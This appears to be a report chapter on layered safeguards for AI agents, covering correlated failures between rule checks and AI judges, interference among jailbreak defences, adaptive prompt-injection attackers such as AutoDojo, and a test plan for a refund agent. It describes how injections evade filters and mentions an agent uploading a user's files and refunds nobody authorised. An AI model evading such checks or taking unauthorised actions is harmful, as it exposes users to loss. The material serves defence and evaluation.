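Suppose two checks each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If they miss exactly the same actions, 10% still get through and the second check adds nothing. Most pairs fall somewhere in between. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

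Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the checks' mistakes. For two checks that each miss 10%, the formula becomes 0.01 + 0.09ρ. With ρ = 0.5, the two checks together miss 5.5%, more than five times the 1% they would miss if their mistakes were independent.

Two language models that read the same text will probably fail on the same cases, because a deletion that looks like routine maintenance to one will probably look routine to the other. Software engineers had this problem long before language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Nogueira and colleagues recently found the same pattern in code written by twelve language models.

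A model and a network block have much less in common. The block checks a destination against a list, so wording that deceives the model has no effect on the block. Both can still fail together if the list is too broad, as it was when Claude Cowork uploaded a user's files through an approved domain.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the overlap between five checks on 560 actions that a check should block. One check was a set of 174 rules that match patterns in an action's text, and the other four were language models acting as judges. The table shows the rules paired with one judge, and that judge paired with another.

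| Pair | Missed separately | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The formula above gives a correlation of about zero for the first pair and 0.43 for the second. Using judges from different companies helped little. When Yang counted only outright blocks as catches, the four judges together missed 19 actions, and adding the rules reduced the number missed to two.

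Making one check more accurate doesn't necessarily improve the combination. Extra rules for cloud services lowered the rule set's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught nothing that any three of the judges had jointly missed.

A test's results also depend on how it counts actions that a check refers to a person. One judge missed 1.4% of dangerous actions when referrals counted as catches and 9.8% when they didn't. The lower figure is realistic only if the person then refuses the dangerous actions referred to them.

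Yang couldn't establish that the rules and the judges fail independently, and the first pair had only seven joint misses. Nobody in the tests was trying to get past the checks, and an attacker who knows both can look for actions that both allow. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in a separate set about cloud accounts and similar systems, which the rules mostly didn't cover.

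### When layers interfere

Multiplying miss rates also assumes that each defence works as well in combination as it does alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this with seven defences against jailbreaks on Vicuna-7B, an old open model. One of them, a guard model, accounted for nearly all of the protection, so they also tested the other six without it. They expected attacks to succeed for 47% of harmful requests, based on each defence's separate results. With all six together, attacks succeeded for 57%. The best of the six alone had let through 65%, so combining them helped, but by less than half as much as predicted.

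The full stack also refused more harmless requests than expected. When the seven defences were tested separately, 60% of harmless requests were refused by at least one of them, but the full stack refused 83%. Some defences change the prompt, so later ones respond to different text than they did when tested alone. These figures come from a chatbot and don't predict an agent's error rates, but an agent can have the same problem if one defence rewrites an email before another checks it.

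False alarms add up even when layers don't interfere with each other. Three checks that each block 2% of harmless actions will together block about 5.9% of them if the checks' errors are independent.

Removing one defence at a time shows what each contributes. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, using a chatbot that had three secrets in its system prompt. None of 5,000 attacks leaked anything when every defence was in place, but 23 did when a hard-coded filter on the model's output was removed. The researchers, several of whom work for a company that sells AI testing tools, conclude that only the filter withstood the attacks.

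But the filter's perfect score partly reflects the scoring method. The filter blocked text copied from the system prompt, and the scoring program checked for much the same thing, so both could have missed a secret in an altered form. Without the filter, none of the 23 leaks scored high enough to include a whole secret, although each of the remaining defences had eventually failed badly when tested alone. Combining them seems to have helped a lot, even though most of them relied on the model.

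One useful measure of a layer's contribution is the share of attacks it stops among those that got past the other layers. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), a check on the model's response stopped about 60% of the attacks that had passed two earlier layers. A success rate measured on all attacks would also count those the earlier layers already stop, so it would not show how much the check adds.

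### Repeated attempts

Stacking defences also helps against an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Another independent layer that stops nine attacks in ten would lower the chance to 0.1% per attempt and 9.5% over 100 attempts. Keeping the chance over 100 attempts below 1% requires a success rate of about 0.01% per attempt.

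Real attempts aren't independent, partly because some situations are easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks succeed 1% of the time on average across a test's 100 scenarios. They might succeed 1% of the time in every scenario, or every time in one scenario and never in the other 99. A single attempt at each scenario can't distinguish these cases. After 100 attempts at each, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 63 scenarios in the first case, but in only one in the second.

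Attackers also learn. Deep and colleagues' automated attacker made ten attempts per round and used the responses to plan the next ten. After 25 rounds, all the defences that relied on the model had begun to leak, but none had failed completely. They failed completely between rounds 39 and 277, usually going from leaking almost nothing to leaking nearly everything in one round. A test that stopped after 250 attempts would have made them look much stronger than they were.

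An attack success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts per scenario and what the attacker could see after each attempt. Retrying helps an attacker less against a fixed rule. For example, a refund tool that rejects sums above the price paid will reject the same call every time, so the attacker has to find a different call that the rule allows.

### AutoDojo's comparison of ten defences

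*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of persistent attacker so that developers can repeat the test on any defence. It starts with existing injections and ranks them by how often they work against the defended agent. A language model reads the ranked list, suggests why some attempts failed and writes a new injection. AutoDojo tries the new injection on several user tasks and adds its score to the list. By default, it repeats this cycle six times for each attacker goal.

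The attacking model receives only the number of successes. Unlike the attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second*, it has no information about which defence it faces, so it is a weaker but more ordinary attacker.

The researchers tested five models on 389 pairs of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel settings, and the table gives the results for two of them. "Fixed" is the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack, and "adaptive" is the success rate of AutoDojo's attack. The utility figures come from runs without an attack.

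| Defence | GPT-4o mini: utility | Fixed | Adaptive | GPT-5.4-mini: utility | Fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% | 77.2% | 6.9% | 8.7% |
| Reminder | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% | 80.7% | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Spotlighting (delimiters) | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% | 70.2% | 3.1% | 5.4% |
| PromptGuard | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% | 84.2% | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% | 47.4% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
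| Protect AI | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% | 50.9% | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% | 71.9% | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% | 73.7% | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 50.9% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 52.6% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% | 66.7% | 0.5% | 1.8% |

The reminder is a sentence, placed before each tool result, telling the agent not to follow instructions in that result. DataFilter is a language model that removes planted instructions. ROPE blocks a call if a sensitive argument, such as the payee, comes from outside text rather than the user.

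With GPT-4o mini, the four defences that restrict actions clearly performed best. CaMeL stopped every attack but reduced utility by 40 percentage points, while Progent and ROPE were slightly less secure but reduced utility by only 3.5 and 7 points. Most of the filters performed much better against the fixed attack than against the adaptive one. PIGuard went from a perfect score to 28.0%, partly because AutoDojo could write injections that read like ordinary billing details.

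With GPT-5.4-mini, the gaps nearly disappear. The reminder let through 2.1% of attacks and CaMeL 1.8%, a difference of a single attack, and the agent completed far more tasks with the reminder. This suggests that developers should compare defences on the model they plan to deploy, since the more restrictive ones may sacrifice many completed tasks there for little extra protection. The result doesn't show that a sentence in the prompt is as safe as a structural limit, because the test allowed only six rounds and a more persistent attacker could find wording that gets past the reminder.

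Attack success also depends on how much the user's request leaves open. With GPT-4o mini and PIGuard, adaptive attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the request gave every detail, 31.1% when details such as the payee were in a document, and 54.2% when the document also determined the action, as in "do everything on my to-do list". The last group had only four user tasks. With Progent, DRIFT or ROPE, the success rate was about 10% or less in all three groups.

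How much a defence reduces utility depends on the benchmark. On AgentDyn's more open-ended tasks, Progent cut GPT-4o mini's utility from 46.7% to 6.7%, while ROPE cut it only to 43.3%. ROPE's success calls for some caution because four of its authors also built AutoDojo and nobody else has yet repeated the comparison.

Ma and colleagues ran each test once and didn't combine defences. AutoDojo sometimes scores below the fixed attack because it must report a newly written injection even if an old one works better, whereas a real attacker would use whichever worked.

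### Testing a refund agent

A benchmark can help a developer choose defences, but it can't show how well a particular agent works with its own tools, rules and staff. To test its refund agent before release, the shop could set up a copy with simulated payments and run seven kinds of test.

| Test | What the shop does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | Replays past requests with known correct outcomes | Share of correct refunds and refusals; time and cost per request |
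| Overeager actions | Gives the agent chances to go too far, such as one broken cup in an order of six | Share of runs with a refund or other change that nobody authorised |
| Fixed injections | Plants a saved set of attacks in messages and attachments after every update | Attack success rate, and any rise since the last version |
| Adaptive injections | Has people and a program attack the complete system, knowing its defences | Share of attacker goals reached within 1, 10 and 100 attempts; money lost |
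| Long sessions | States a limit early, such as "no refund until the warehouse replies", then continues through several compactions | Share of limits broken, compared with short sessions |
| Many rules | Repeats the same requests with 10, 40 and all of the shop's rules in the prompt | Violations per rule that applies |
| Overloaded approvers | Puts wrong refunds at random points in employees' normal queues | Share refused, by position in the queue; share of correct refunds refused |

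The ordinary requests should include tasks where the right action depends on what the agent reads, such as a courier's message that a parcel is lost. Wang and colleagues found that most benchmarks lack such tasks. The approver test should keep wrong refunds rare, so that employees don't check more carefully than they normally would.

The shop's customers may also be attackers, a threat that AgentDojo leaves out because it assumes an honest user. A customer might falsely claim that a parcel never arrived and ask for a refund of exactly the price paid, which every limit on the refund tool allows. Narisetty and colleagues list attacks that stay within an agent's permitted actions as the next thing to test. The shop could compare the agent's losses from such attacks with those of its human staff on the same requests.

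To find out which defences fail together, developers can send each dangerous call to every check, even after one has blocked it, and count the calls that more than one check misses. They can then switch off one layer at a time to see whether harm rises. They still need to test attacks on the complete system, because layers can interfere with each other.

The number of scenarios tested limits how low an attack success rate the shop can claim. If no attack succeeds in 300 independent scenarios, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence.

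The shop should also log the exact model version for every call. In Yang's experiment, the provider used a different version from the one requested for 50 of one judge's 112 batches. After a change like that, earlier test results may not reliably predict how the agent will behave.

### What industry and official guidance asks for

The Frontier Model Forum's June 2026 brief advises deployers to isolate agents, give them the least access they need, check inputs and outputs, monitor for unusual behaviour and, where appropriate, keep audit logs. It also recommends that a person confirm high-stakes or irreversible actions. For the underlying infrastructure, it refers deployers to the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 and to frameworks from NIST, the US standards agency, including the Cybersecurity Framework and SP 800-53. These cover computer security in general, and the Forum acknowledges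 that existing frameworks don't address the new problems agents create.

Least privilege is the defence best supported by measurements. Progent and ROPE remained effective against AutoDojo's adaptive attacks, although Progent's results on open-ended tasks show that limits can also make an agent nearly useless. The argument for sandboxes relies more on how they work, because vendors have mostly measured how many approval prompts sandboxes save rather than how much harm they prevent.

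Researchers have tested input filters thoroughly, and the results support the Forum's advice not to rely on detection alone. Deep and colleagues report that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, recommends filtering outputs to catch leaked system prompts. Their own test supports this for text copied word for word, but it doesn't show that a filter would catch a wrong refund.

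Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so the evidence for human confirmation is much less encouraging than the recommendation suggests. The Forum warns that people may click through prompts, which can create an "illusion of oversight". It gives no figures on how many unsafe actions monitoring or audit logs prevent. Logs can help the shop trace a wrong refund, but they can stop one only if someone reads them before the money leaves.

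The Forum lists standard tests as an open problem, both for attacks and for reliability on sensitive tasks with no attacker. Until such tests exist, two companies that follow the same advice may report results that can't be compared. For example, one might allow attackers a single attempt while the other allows a hundred.
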